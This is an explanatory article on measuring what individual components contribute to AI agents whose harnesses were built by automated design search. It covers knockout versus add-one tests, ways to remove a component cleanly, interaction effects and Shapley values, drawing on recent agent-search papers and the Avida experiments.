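# Knockout tests of the components that automated agent-design search discovers

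## What does an agent-design search produce, and what is a knockout?

A knockout test, or leave-one-out test, measures what one part contributes to a finished AI agent. The experimenter removes the part, reruns the otherwise unchanged agent on the same tasks, and treats the change in score as that part's contribution. The test is most interesting when an automated search assembled the agent and the published result is a single benchmark score for the whole.

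### Model, harness and score

An agent of this kind consists of a large language model and a harness, the software around it (prompts, tools, memory and control code). The model takes in and produces only text. It can write a command, but the harness has to execute it, return the output, store earlier results and determine when the work is finished. In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) prefer "scaffold" but note that "harness" is now common.

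The harness can greatly affect an agent's performance. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists results for agents that all use the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The weakest agent solves 13.9% of the tasks and the strongest 37.6%. Most of these figures come from a public leaderboard where different teams submit results, so differences in running conditions may explain some of the spread, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

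One complete attempt by an agent at one task is a rollout. Models choose their words partly at random, so two rollouts of the same agent at the same task can end differently, and experimenters often run several. The usual summary is pass@1, the mean success rate of single attempts. With $k$ rollouts at each task $x$ in a benchmark $D$, and $r = 1$ for a success and $0$ for a failure,

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x, j).$$

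A design search is an automated loop that edits the harness to raise such a score while the model stays fixed. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), a study of where the gains from these searches come from, writes the aim as $\max_H J(M, H)$, which means finding the harness $H$ that gives the model $M$ the highest expected score $J$.

### One turn of the loop

In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, the search starts from a seed agent that has only one tool, for running shell commands, and no memory files or helper agents. The seed attempts every task in Terminal-Bench 2 at least twice. A second agent reads the records of those attempts and writes a report on why each task failed or succeeded. A third agent reads the reports, edits the harness files, and notes which tasks it expects each edit to fix and which the edit might break.

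The next round begins with rollouts of the edited harness. The program compares the new results with those predictions, task by task, and reverts edits that fail this check. If the harness's overall pass@1 is higher than that of any earlier version, it becomes the new best. The agents then write new reports and edits. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised pass@1 from 69.7% to 77.0%, a gain equal to six or seven of the 89 tasks.

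Search tasks are the tasks whose scores guide the search, and held-out tasks are those the search never uses. Lin and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to guide the search and to report its main result, though they also tested the final harness on a second benchmark. Lee and colleagues also used the same tasks for both purposes on Terminal-Bench 2, arguing that the benchmark is too small and too expensive to divide, but in their mathematics experiment they searched on 250 problems and reported results on 200 others. *HarnessFlow* (2026), which describes a tree search over complete harnesses, is stricter. It selects the candidate with the best score on one set of tasks and reports that candidate's score on a separate set. The separation matters because, when scores are noisy, the winning candidate probably owes some of its score to luck.

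### How the main searches differ

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for harness optimizers, sorts them by which parts of the harness they may change and the role the language model plays in the search. Early methods rewrote only prompts, but the methods relevant to knockouts can change the program itself.

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), had a language model, the meta-agent, write whole new agents as code. Their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, keeps an archive of every agent and its score, usually starting with a few well-known hand-made designs. The meta-agent reads the archive, describes a new idea, implements it and checks twice that the design is novel. The program then scores the new agent on validation tasks, with up to five rounds of repair if the code crashes, and adds it to the archive whatever its score. In one experiment on small visual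 puzzles, the search ran for 25 iterations, using 20 puzzles to guide it and keeping 60 for testing. The best agent relied on an elaborate feedback step, which Hu and colleagues traced to ideas that first appeared in iterations 5, 11 and 12.

AFlow arranges its candidates in a tree instead of a list. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, adapted Monte Carlo tree search, a method that divides its effort between promising branches and neglected ones. Each point in the tree is a complete workflow: a program that calls the model several times in a set order. To pick the workflow to edit next, AFlow takes the highest-scoring ones plus the blank starting template, $n$ in all, and draws workflow $i$, with score $s_i$, with probability

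$$P(i) = \lambda\,\frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha(s_j - s_{\max})}},$$

where $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$. A fifth of the probability is thus spread evenly and the rest leans towards high scores. A language model makes one change to the chosen workflow, the program runs the result five times on the validation tasks, and the outcome goes back into the parent's record so that later edits can draw on it. Validation tasks come from a fifth of the data; the other four fifths are for testing.

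In both methods, the program that designs the agent is separate from it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead has a coding agent improve its own source code, starting with a command-line tool and a simple file editor. In each iteration, the search picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines logs of its own failures, proposes one new feature and adds it to a copy of itself. The copy then attempts 10 coding tasks, and 50 more if it can still edit code; only the most promising agents go on to 200. Eighty iterations raised the score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repair tasks from real Python projects, from 20.0% to 50.0%. The discovered features included finer editing tools and a step that makes several attempts and picks the best.

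Searches from 2026 tend to let a capable coding agent change any part of the harness, with little other structure. In Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness, the agent that proposes new harnesses is Claude Code, a commercial coding assistant. It has a folder with the source code, scores and full execution records of all earlier candidates. It chooses which to read, and can change one line or rewrite the program. A typical run scores about 60 harnesses in 20 iterations. Lin and colleagues instead divide the harness into seven types of file, including the system prompt (the standing instructions), tool code, long-term memory and middleware (code that intervenes between the model's steps). Separate files make it much easier to identify components later, where a component is a part of the discovered harness that can be removed separately.

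### Why the winner is a bundle

Lin and colleagues' search started from a bare seed agent and added a memory file of 12 lessons, a 1,364-line shell tool, a hook that forces a final check before the agent may stop, and 79 lines of general working rules in the prompt. The headline gain of 7.3 points is the combined effect of these additions, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

Part of the difficulty is that edits arrive in groups. Suppose one round brings three edits, worth +4, 0 and −2 points, and that their effects simply add up. The harness gains two points and becomes the new best, even though only one of its new components is useful, one has no effect and one is harmful. A rule based only on the total score can't separate them. *HERO* (2026), a paper on program generation that ran Meta-Harness for comparison, kept the initial harness unless some candidate beat it. This guards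 against adopting a group of edits that is worse overall, but it doesn't remove a harmful edit from a group that is better overall.

Grouped edits can also hide a useful component. In the Terminal-Bench 2 run of Lee and colleagues, the first candidates combined repairs to the program's structure with changes to the prompt, and the scores fell. The proposing agent suspected the prompt changes that the candidates shared, so it tried the structural repairs separately. It later moved to a safer addition, which became the best candidate of the run. The agent separated some of the edits' effects only because the scores had fallen, and it would have had much less reason to do so if they had risen.

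Making one change at a time only partly shows what each component contributes to the final agent. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) instructs its proposer to add exactly one new mechanism to the current best harness. AFlow also works in single steps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the path to its best workflow added prebuilt operations in rounds 2 and 3 and adjusted prompts in rounds 8 and 10. In such a search, the difference between parent and child comes from one edit, apart from noise, but it shows only how that edit affected the agent at that point. A later edit may take over the function of an earlier component, which then stays in the code but no longer does anything.

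Some searches deliberately keep edits that lowered the score. The Darwin Gödel Machine archives any child that can still edit code, because a weak agent may have strong descendants. The lineage of its best SWE-bench agent includes two such drops, at iterations 4 and 56. Each drop may have been chance, the new feature may have helped only once it was combined with others, or later agents may have inherited a harmful change. The lineage's scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

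### Three experiments called "ablation"

Machine-learning papers use the word "ablation" for almost any experiment that removes something. Papers on design search use it for three different experiments, only one of which is a knockout.

Researchers can knock out part of the search procedure and run the search again from the start. Zhang and colleagues did this with two variants of the Darwin Gödel Machine. In one, the agent that writes the modifications never improves. The other has no archive, so each new agent builds on the latest version. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), by Liu, Liu and colleagues, applies the same kind of test to a successor that adds two ways of preparing an edit. The editing agent can compare its own rollouts on several tasks, or compare its rollout on one task with that of an agent from another lineage. On 60 programming tasks, the full search raised the score from 50.8%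 to 93.2%. The score reached 79.7% without the comparison across tasks and 74.6% without the comparison across lineages.

Both kinds of comparison are part of the search, not components of the winning agent, and each variant of the search ended with a different agent. The 18.6-point gap between the full search and the weaker variant therefore can't be attributed to any tool or prompt. The gap also includes chance differences between separate searches, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how many independent runs they could make.

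A different experiment leaves the procedure intact but forbids one kind of edit. In *Learning to Be A Doctor*, Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for workflows that diagnose skin diseases from photographs. The full search produced a workflow whose first answer was right for 29.28% of the test images. They then banned one operation at a time. Accuracy was 21.62% when the search could not add a tool node (here, a search for similar images) and 19.37% when it could not modify prompts. When it could not remove nodes, accuracy was 28.83%, which is about one image fewer than the full search in a test set of 224. Deleting surplus parts therefore barely improved accuracy, which is one reason to expect inert parts in a finished design.

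The drop of 7.66 points under the first ban may not measure the value of the image-search tool, because a search that can't use a tool may build something else in its place. AFlow's search did this when Zhang and colleagues withheld the prebuilt operations they normally supply, such as an "ensemble" that combines several answers. It wrote ensemble-like structures of its own and still reached 93.1% on GSM8K, against 93.5% in the main comparison. This shows that AFlow can manage without a prebuilt ensemble, but the experiment didn't test what happens when a finished workflow loses its ensemble.

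A knockout answers that last sort of question. The search is over and the agent is frozen. The experimenter removes one discovered component, gives no search a chance to compensate, and scores what remains. If $S(A)$ is the score of the finished agent and $S(A_{-i})$ its score without component $i$, the knockout effect is

$$\Delta_i = S(A) - S(A_{-i}),$$

with the same model and tasks on both sides. A positive value means that the component was helping, a value near zero that the agent can do without it, and a negative value that it was doing harm. The test is also far cheaper than repeating a search. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, whereas a knockout needs only a new set of rollouts for each component.

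An experiment labeled an ablation may be an add-one test rather than a knockout. Lin and colleagues' "component-level ablations," for example, put one evolved component into the seed agent and leave everything else at the seed's settings. This isolates the component, but it measures the component's effect in a nearly empty harness. Because components interact, a knockout can give a different result.

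A knockout measures what a component adds to a particular agent, with a particular model, on particular tasks, and changing any of these can change the result. Lin and colleagues' finished harness beat the seed by 7.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2 with the model used in the search, GPT-5.4 at its "high" reasoning setting. The advantage was 2.3 points with the same model at its "medium" setting, and 10.1 points with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tasks people have checked for solvability, the advantage was 0.4 points, so the components together added almost nothing there, whatever each contributed on Terminal-Bench 2.

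## How is one component removed without breaking the others?

Measuring the knockout effect requires removing one component while leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. But the parts of a harness refer to one another. Prompts name tools, tools run scripts, and a hook may wait for a file that another component writes. Careless removal breaks the parts that depend on the missing component, and the score then drops for reasons unrelated to what that component contributed.

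Most of the work comes before scoring. The experimenter lists the differences between the seed agent and the final agent, groups them into components, and maps which components depend on which. The experimenter then chooses how to remove each component, checks that the reduced agent runs, and confirms from logs that the component was active in the full agent. New rollouts are worth running only after these checks.

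### From a list of differences to a dependency map

The list starts as a diff, a line-by-line comparison of two versions of the code. Lin and colleagues designed their harness to make the diff easy to read. Each of the seven component types has its own files, and the search saves every logical edit as one commit in git, a version-control system, so a programmer can later undo that edit alone. The bare seed also helps, because if the seed had already been fitted to the benchmark, they couldn't have told whether a gain came from the search or the seed.

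The differences can't always be grouped by file, though. A tool's description and its code are in separate files, but neither is much use without the other. The evolved shell tool is one file with at least two functions. It shows the agent hints taken from files near each command, and it contains a guard on publishing results, which Lin and colleagues blame for ending some hard tasks too early. Removing the whole file takes away a probable benefit and a probable harm together, and their effects may cancel out. Undoing single commits allows finer removals, but if a later commit rewrote the same lines, someone has to decide by hand what the file should contain.

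The dependency map records what each component needs in order to work. For example, *HARNESS²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises the harness for each new task. The system extends Lin and colleagues' file layout to eight component types and checks every revised harness before running it. One type is the skill, a written procedure that the agent loads when needed. The check fails if a skill's name doesn't appear word for word in the prompt text that the model always receives, or if a skill calls a script that doesn't exist. A skill therefore has a trigger line in the prompt and often a helper script. If the experimenter deletes only the script, the skill directs the agent to a missing file. If the experimenter deletes only the skill, the trigger line points to nothing. Deleting only the trigger line leaves the skill on disk, where the agent will probably never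 open it.

A component with dependants therefore has to go together with them. If $D$ is the set of components that can't work without component $i$, the experimenter removes $i$ and $D$ at once, and the resulting drop belongs to the group. One more variant, without $D$ but with $i$ still in place, gives the part of the drop that is due to $i$ alone:

$$S(A_{-D}) - S(A_{-(D \cup \{i\})}).$$

Two skills may use a parsing script that the agent also runs directly. Once both skills are removed, the script's remaining value to the agent is how much performance drops when the script is removed too. That drop should be about zero if only the skills used the script.

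An automatic check of names won't find dependencies that lie in what the text means, so the experimenter has to read it. Lin and colleagues report that the agent depends on the evolved tools, middleware and memory to carry out the working rules in the evolved prompt. Their file layout is loosely coupled, so adding middleware doesn't require editing the prompt, but a later edit can still add a prompt rule that assumes the middleware is there.

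### Deletion, return to the seed's version, and neutral replacement

Suppose the seed agent can change files only through shell commands. The search adds an editing tool, `edit_file`, and a line in the prompt telling the agent to use it for every change. The full agent solves 60 of 100 tasks. An experimenter deletes the tool but forgets to delete the prompt line. The model keeps calling the missing tool, gets an error, tries again with other arguments, and on some tasks runs out of steps. This reduced agent solves 48 tasks. When the experimenter deletes the prompt line too, the agent edits through the shell from the start and solves 55.

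In this invented case, the tool and its instruction account for five tasks. The other seven tasks in the first drop were lost because of failed calls, so the careless deletion made the tool look more than twice as valuable as it was.

Deleting a component and cleaning up the references to it shows how the agent would perform if it shipped without that component. Deletion also shortens the prompt, which can matter in itself. The result is badly misleading when the component is a rewritten version of something the seed already had. For example, Lin and colleagues' evolved shell replaced the seed's only tool. Without it, the agent couldn't run any commands, so its score would collapse regardless of what the search's changes contributed.

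Restoring the seed's version of the component avoids that collapse. When the experimenter puts the plain shell back, the drop in performance measures what the search's changes to the shell added. But the search has since fitted the rest of the harness to the new version. If the evolved shell accepts a time limit as an argument and the prompt recommends setting one, the old shell may reject the call, causing the same failed calls as before. A wholly new component has no seed version, so for it this method is the same as deletion.

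Neutral replacement swaps the component for an inactive stand-in of similar size, so references to it still resolve and the layout of the harness stays the same. This method suits text and background mechanisms better than tools. If a dummy `edit_file` replies "not available", the agent still uses a step on every call. A dummy that reports success would be worse, because the agent would carry on as if it had changed the file.

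Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessMinusMinus*, tested a background mechanism by disabling only part of it. In their harness, the model can write down several future actions at once, with conditions, and the harness later executes them without calling the model again. In a test on 257 programming tasks, they switched off the execution of these stored actions but still had the model write them. Token use rose from 13,170 to 16,190 per task, while success rose slightly, from 93.77% to 95.33%, or four more tasks. Because the model wrote the actions in both versions, the comparison isolates the tokens saved by executing them. Testing whether those savings exceed the tokens used to write the actions would require deleting the mechanism entirely.

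Running two of the three methods is often worthwhile. If a clean deletion and a neutral replacement give similar drops, neither prompt length nor a broken reference is likely to explain much of the result. If the drops differ widely, the experimenter should look at the rollouts before attributing either drop to the component.

### Controlling for prompt length with shuffled text

When the component is a passage of prompt text, deletion changes two things at once. The model loses the passage's content, and it also reads a shorter prompt at every call. A neutral text of the same length separates them:

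$$S_{\text{passage}} - S_{\text{deleted}} = (S_{\text{passage}} - S_{\text{neutral}}) + (S_{\text{neutral}} - S_{\text{deleted}}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the content and the second is the effect of having that much extra text there at all.

In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested the effect of giving agents a plan written beforehand for each task. The agents handled simulated customer-service requests for a shop, such as returns and changes to orders. For the control condition, the researchers replaced the plan with shuffled words from the shop's policy, repeated or cut to match the plan's word count and presented in the same wrapper. Over 265 matched pairs of runs, with four models and 23 tasks, agents succeeded 7.17 percentage points more often with the real plan than with the shuffled text (90% interval 1.15 to 13.36).

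If the shuffled text confused the agents, the plan would look good by comparison even if it didn't help. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the shuffled text with no added text. Success was 1.89 points higher with the shuffled text, with an interval from about −3.5 to 7.1. This result shows no sign of harm, but the interval is wide enough that the shuffled text could still lower success by a few points.

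These plans were added by hand to a minimal harness rather than discovered by a search, but the control works the same way for a knockout. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of words, but passages with the same number of words can differ in their number of tokens, the units in which a model reads text. A shuffled list of words also doesn't read like instructions. A coherent but irrelevant passage would be a stricter control because it would also match the plan's readability.

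Jiang and colleagues matched the number of tokens in a test of instructions for household tasks in a text simulation, but they also ran some conditions without padding. In these, success was 65.70% with the full instructions and 62.01% with only the paragraph on types of task. That 3.69-point drop includes any effect of the shorter prompt. A shorter prompt doesn't always reduce total token use. With only the general guidance, success fell to 49.21% and token use rose from 31,440 to 38,940 per task, probably because struggling agents took more steps.

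### Null instructions in digital evolution

Neutral replacement predates language-model agents. In 2003, *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, used it to study the parts of programs that no one had designed. The programs evolved in Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. Programs that compute certain logic functions receive more of it. The most highly rewarded function, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree.

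In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. They replaced each instruction in turn with one that does nothing and tested which functions the program could still perform. Replacing any one of 35 instructions stopped it from performing EQU. The program also used 22 of those 35 for simpler functions. The same kind of sharing makes it hard to remove one component of a harness without breaking others.

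Deleting instructions, rather than replacing them with null ones, would have disturbed the programs much more. Some Avida instructions modify the one just before them, so a deletion can change what the neighbouring instructions do. A deletion also shortens the program, which affects its processing time because Avida allocates that time partly in proportion to length. A null instruction keeps both position and length fixed, as a neutral passage does in a prompt.

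The experiment also showed that removing one thing at a time can miss parts that are in use. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, and Lenski and colleagues repeated the test on the first EQU program in each of the 23. The number of essential instructions ranged from 17 to 43, with a median of 28. The lowest count was suspicious because the shortest EQU program they could write by hand had 19 instructions. The evolved program turned out to be partly redundant, so replacing some of its instructions one at a time did no visible damage even though the program used them. Lenski and colleagues therefore treat their counts as minimum estimates. A knockout can likewise make a harness component look useless when another component backs it up.

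### Checking that the reduced agent runs and that the component was active

A program can catch some breakages before any rollout. The validator in HARNESS² rejects scripts that don't compile and skills with missing helper files or no trigger line. The same checks would work on a harness after a knockout. They would miss a prompt that refers to a removed tool without naming it, so it is also necessary to run a few trial rollouts and count the failed tool calls.

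That count has to be compared with the full agent's own failure rate. Xu and colleagues tested one model in one unmodified harness and found that 0.8% of tool calls failed on a benchmark of office and coding work, but 14.4% failed on a benchmark of longer professional tasks. A failure rate of 10% would suggest a broken reference on the first benchmark but would be normal on the second.

Logs from the full agent show whether it used the component being tested. In HARNESS² the system prompt enters every model call, but a skill enters only when the agent loads it, and a script does nothing until the agent runs it. If a skill never loaded during the benchmark, its contents can't have affected the score, though its trigger line may have. Any drop in score after removing that skill is noise or a side effect of the removal.

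A component can also be active too rarely to explain a result. When Jiang and colleagues added their mechanism to Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, token use on 98 programming tasks fell by 29.54% and the success rate didn't change. But according to the logs, the harness skipped only 18 model calls across all 98 tasks. If each skipped call would have used about as many tokens as an average one, those 18 explain roughly a tenth of the reduction. The rest presumably comes from the context management and the rules for finishing a task that Jiang and colleagues added at the same time.

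Some rollouts end before the component acts, and the analysis has to either keep or drop them. In 25 of Zhang and colleagues' 265 pairs, at least one conversation ended before the harness could insert the plan or the shuffled text. They kept these pairs in the main analysis, then repeated it with only the other 240, which moved the estimate from 7.17 to 7.50 points. Dropping the pairs was fairly safe because those conversations had ended before the two conditions differed. It would be riskier for a skill that the agent chooses to load, since the remaining runs would be the ones where the agent had selected the skill as suited to the task.

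During scoring, everything outside the removed component should stay the same. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares whole harnesses on medical tasks, lists what to hold fixed: the tasks and their environments, the exact model version, the serving software, the context window, the time limit and the set of random seeds. It lets prompts, retry rules, stopping rules and sampling settings vary because they belong to the harnesses being compared. In a knockout, those should stay fixed too, unless one of them is the component being removed.

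Occasionally the experimenter can remove a component without new rollouts, but only if it acts after everything else has finished. Zhang and colleagues also tested a verifier that reads the end of a finished conversation and can reject the result but can't change it. They removed it by ignoring its rejections in the recorded runs. The share of runs that ended in an accepted but wrong result rose from 20.96% to 57.21%, very close to the 58.30% in separate runs that never had a verifier.

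### Frozen removal and renewed search

All of these methods work on a frozen agent. The alternative is to search again with the component forbidden, much as Zhuang and colleagues banned one kind of edit at a time. Xu and colleagues removed prompt text, skills or scripts from the improved harnesses without rerunning the improvement process. They note that this tests what the retained components contribute, not whether the process could have compensated for their absence.

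Frozen removal measures reliance. Let $A^{*}_{-i}$ be the agent that a new search finds when it may not use component $i$. The loss after a renewed search is then

$$S(A) - S(A^{*}_{-i}) = \Delta_i - \left[S(A^{*}_{-i}) - S(A_{-i})\right],$$

where the bracket is the amount that the search recovers by finding a substitute. In the invented example, a clean removal of `edit_file` and its prompt line cost five tasks. A new search without the tool might write a script that does the same job and end only one task short. The finished agent relies on its editor for five tasks, but the search could replace four of them.

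Deciding whether to remove a component from an existing agent requires the frozen result, while deciding which kinds of edit to allow in the next search requires the renewed one. Separate searches also differ by luck, so the bracket can be negative if the second search goes badly.

*Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (2026) is another example of frozen removal. Its search builds a separate harness for each of several models. The experimenters froze these harnesses and replayed every test task without the controller, the code that coordinates the agent's work from outside the model. The controllers' jobs varied by harness, from ordering experiments to managing submissions, so the average effect of removing them describes a category of component and may not match the effect of removing any particular controller.

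In the Avida study, the two kinds of test gave very different results. Most of the essential instructions in the frozen EQU program also served simpler functions, which suggests that those functions were indispensable. But when Lenski and colleagues reran evolution in 36 environments, each of which withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, EQU still evolved by other routes. It did so in 124 of 360 populations, or 34%, against 46% with every reward in place, a difference that could be due to chance. When they rewarded only EQU, it didn't evolve in any of 50 populations.

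## Why do removing a component and adding it alone give different answers?

A knockout test removes a component while every other discovered component stays in place, and an add-one test adds it with none of the others present. If components acted independently, both tests would give the same number. In practice the results can differ widely, and a component that looks worthless in one test may account for the whole gain in the other.

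### Defining the effects

Let $N$ be the set of $n$ components that a search discovered. For any subset $A$ of $N$, let $v(A)$ be the expected score of the seed agent with exactly those components added, meaning its average over enough rollouts that luck no longer matters. The seed scores $v(\varnothing)$ and the finished agent scores $v(N)$. Papers on design search usually report the joint gain, $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

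In this notation, the knockout effect $\Delta_i$ and the add-one effect $a_i$ of component $i$ are

$$\Delta_i = v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\}), \qquad a_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing).$$

The interaction between components $i$ and $j$ is the amount by which their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

$$I_{ij} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

The same four scores can be grouped as $[v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{j\})] - [v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)]$, which is the effect of $i$ when $j$ is present minus its effect when $j$ is absent. If the search discovered only these two components, the first bracket is the knockout effect and the second is the add-one effect, so

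$$\Delta_i = a_i + I_{ij}.$$

The two knockout effects therefore add up to the joint gain plus $I_{ij}$, and the two add-one effects add up to the joint gain minus $I_{ij}$. A knockout sum above the joint gain indicates synergy, and one below it indicates redundancy.

With more than two components, larger groups can have effects of their own. Let $m(B)$ be the part of the score that appears only when every component in group $B$ is present, after subtracting what its smaller subgroups contribute. For a single component, $m$ is the add-one effect, and for a pair it is the interaction. A component's knockout effect is the sum of $m(B)$ over every group it belongs to. The full effect of a group of two or more components is therefore included in each member's knockout effect but not in any member's add-one effect.

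The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953 to divide the winnings of a coalition among its members, shares the bonus equally. Imagine adding the components to the seed one at a time, in random order, and recording how much the score rises when component $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{A\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(A\cup\{i\}) - v(A)\bigr] = \sum_{B\ni i}\frac{m(B)}{|B|}.$$

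The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the components in $A$ come before $i$. Shapley values always sum to the joint gain, which is the main reason to use them to split a headline figure among components. With two components, each one's Shapley value is halfway between its add-one effect and its knockout effect.

### Two editors, and two halves of a notebook

Suppose a seed agent scores 40 and can change files only through awkward shell commands. The search adds two file editors that do the same job in slightly different ways. The agent scores 50 with either editor alone and still 50 with both, because it needs only one.

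In a second invented case, the search adds a tool that saves notes to a file and another that reads them back. Each tool is useless without the other, so adding either one alone leaves the score at 40, while adding both raises it to 50.

| Invented case | Neither | Either one alone | Both | Interaction | Knockout, each | Add-one, each | Shapley, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two file editors | 40 | 50 | 50 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
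| Saving and reading notes | 40 | 40 | 50 | +10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The editors together add 10 points, and so do the note tools. The knockout effects sum to 0 for the editors and 20 for the note tools, while the add-one effects sum to 20 for the editors and 0 for the note tools.

Each figure in the table has a different use. A developer deciding whether to delete one editor needs the knockout effect, which is 0 because deleting either editor alone leaves the score unchanged. Deleting both, however, lowers the score by 10 points. A developer who wants to move a single component from the finished agent to another bare agent needs the add-one effect. The Shapley value of 5 divides credit fairly, but no single deletion or addition changes the score by 5 points. The value is also the same whether the components are substitutes or each needs the other, so a report that gives only Shapley values leaves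 out this distinction, which matters most for maintaining the agent.

### Interactions that come from the scale

Two components can have a negative interaction even if they do different work. Suppose the seed solves 40 of 100 tasks, and each of two unrelated components has a 50% chance of fixing any task the seed fails. Either one alone fixes 30 of the 60 failures, for a score of 70. Together they fix 45, for a score of 85, because a task can only be fixed once. The interaction is $85 - 70 - 70 + 40 = -15$, although neither component affects how the other works. Some shortfall like this is likely whenever several useful components act on the same failed tasks, and it grows as the score nears 100%.

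Other scoring rules raise the interaction. On DeepPlanning, a benchmark of travel-planning tasks, an agent that delivers no plan scores zero, so the overall score is the delivery rate times the average quality of the delivered plans. If one component raises delivery from 50% to 100% and another raises quality from 0.4 to 0.6, the score rises from 0.20 to 0.40 with the first alone, 0.30 with the second alone and 0.60 with both. The interaction is +0.10, the product of the two improvements (0.5 × 0.2).

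DeepPlanning also provides a measured case that closely resembles the two editors. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of improving an agent: evolving its harness through search, and separately training the model's weights on successful runs under the evolved harness. On 72 held-out tasks, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.323 with neither change, 0.442 with the evolved harness alone, 0.454 with the training alone and 0.449 with both. Removing either one from the combined system changes the score by less than 0.01, but removing both lowers it by 0.126. The interaction is about −0.12.

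With the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, the gains from the same two changes mostly added up, at 0.133 and 0.126 separately and 0.215 together. Whether two improvements are redundant can depend on the model that uses them. The scores with the evolved harness alone came from an earlier night than the rest, and Tian and colleagues found that the score of an unchanged configuration could drift by up to 0.05 between nights. That drift is too small to explain the redundancy in the larger model, but it could account for the smaller model's combined gain being slightly less than the sum of the separate gains.

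### The add-one table for Agentic Harness Engineering

The best-known component table for a discovered harness comes from Lin and colleagues, who ran an add-one test on Terminal-Bench 2 for each of the four kinds of component their search had evolved.

| Variant | All 89 tasks | 4 easy | 55 medium | 30 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 69.7% | 87.5% | 78.2% | 51.7% |
| Seed + memory | 75.3% | 50.0% | 83.6% | 63.3% |
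| Seed + tools | 73.0% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 46.7% |
| Seed + middleware | 71.9% | 100.0% | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| Seed + system prompt | 67.4% | 75.0% | 78.2% | 46.7% |
| All four together | 77.0% | 100.0% | 88.2% | 53.3% |

Adding each component alone gained 5.6 points for memory, 3.3 for tools and 2.2 for middleware, but lost 2.3 for the system prompt. Lin and colleagues point out that the three gains sum to 11.1 points while the finished agent gained only 7.3, and they conclude that the components' effects don't simply add up.

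That sum leaves out the prompt, which is also in the finished agent. With the prompt's −2.3 points included, the four effects sum to 8.8, only 1.5 points above the joint gain. Noise could easily produce that difference, which amounts to between one and two tasks. The overall scores are therefore weak evidence of interaction.

The following table breaks the results down by difficulty and converts the percentages into changes in the number of tasks solved, compared with the seed. A task that the agent solves in one of two rollouts counts as half a task.

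| Change from the seed, in tasks | All 89 tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | +5.0 | −1.5 | +3.0 | +3.5 |
| Tools | +3.0 | −0.5 | +5.0 | −1.5 |
| Middleware | +2.0 | +0.5 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| System prompt | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Sum of the four | +8.0 | −2.0 | +10.0 | 0.0 |
| All four together | +6.5 | +0.5 | +5.5 | +0.5 |

On the hard tasks, the seed with only memory added scores 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the finished agent and 56.7% for Codex. Lin and colleagues attribute the finished agent's weaker result to interference between components. Memory, middleware and the system prompt all push the agent to verify its work before finishing, so an agent with all three may use up its limited turns on repeated checks.

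Repeated checking may happen in individual rollouts, but the totals can be explained without it. Tools, middleware and the prompt each lowered the hard-task score when added alone, by a total of 3.5 tasks, and memory raised it by the same amount. Adding these effects together predicts no change from the seed, and the finished agent solved half a task more. If repeated checking did much extra harm when the components were combined, the finished agent should have done worse than the sum.

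The shortfall is in the medium tasks, where the separate effects add up to ten more solved tasks but the finished agent solved only 5.5 more. A gain of ten would have meant solving 53 of the 55 tasks, so there was little room left, and several components probably rescue some of the same tasks. Task-by-task results for each variant could show how much of the shortfall comes from this overlap and how much comes from tasks that one component solves and another causes the agent to fail. On the easy tasks, the finished agent did better than the sum of the separate effects, but there are only four of those tasks.

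The difficulty levels also help explain why the search kept components that hurt on hard tasks. The search optimized the total score, and 55 of the 89 tasks are medium. With the evolved tools, the agent solves five more medium tasks and 1.5 fewer hard ones, a net gain by that measure.

### Why a prompt written for other components can't be judged alone

Only the system prompt has a negative add-one effect, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from tools, middleware and memory rather than the prompt. The table doesn't establish this, because the add-one test is less suitable for the prompt than for any other component.

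The search wrote the prompt over several rounds while the other components were also changing, and the agent relies on those components to carry out the prompt's rules. For example, a rule may require a thorough final check, but the tool output that makes such a check quick exists only in the evolved harness. In the bare seed, the agent still tries to follow the rule, so it spends turns and tokens on it without getting the full benefit. A prompt that hurts the seed could therefore help, hurt or have no effect on the finished agent.

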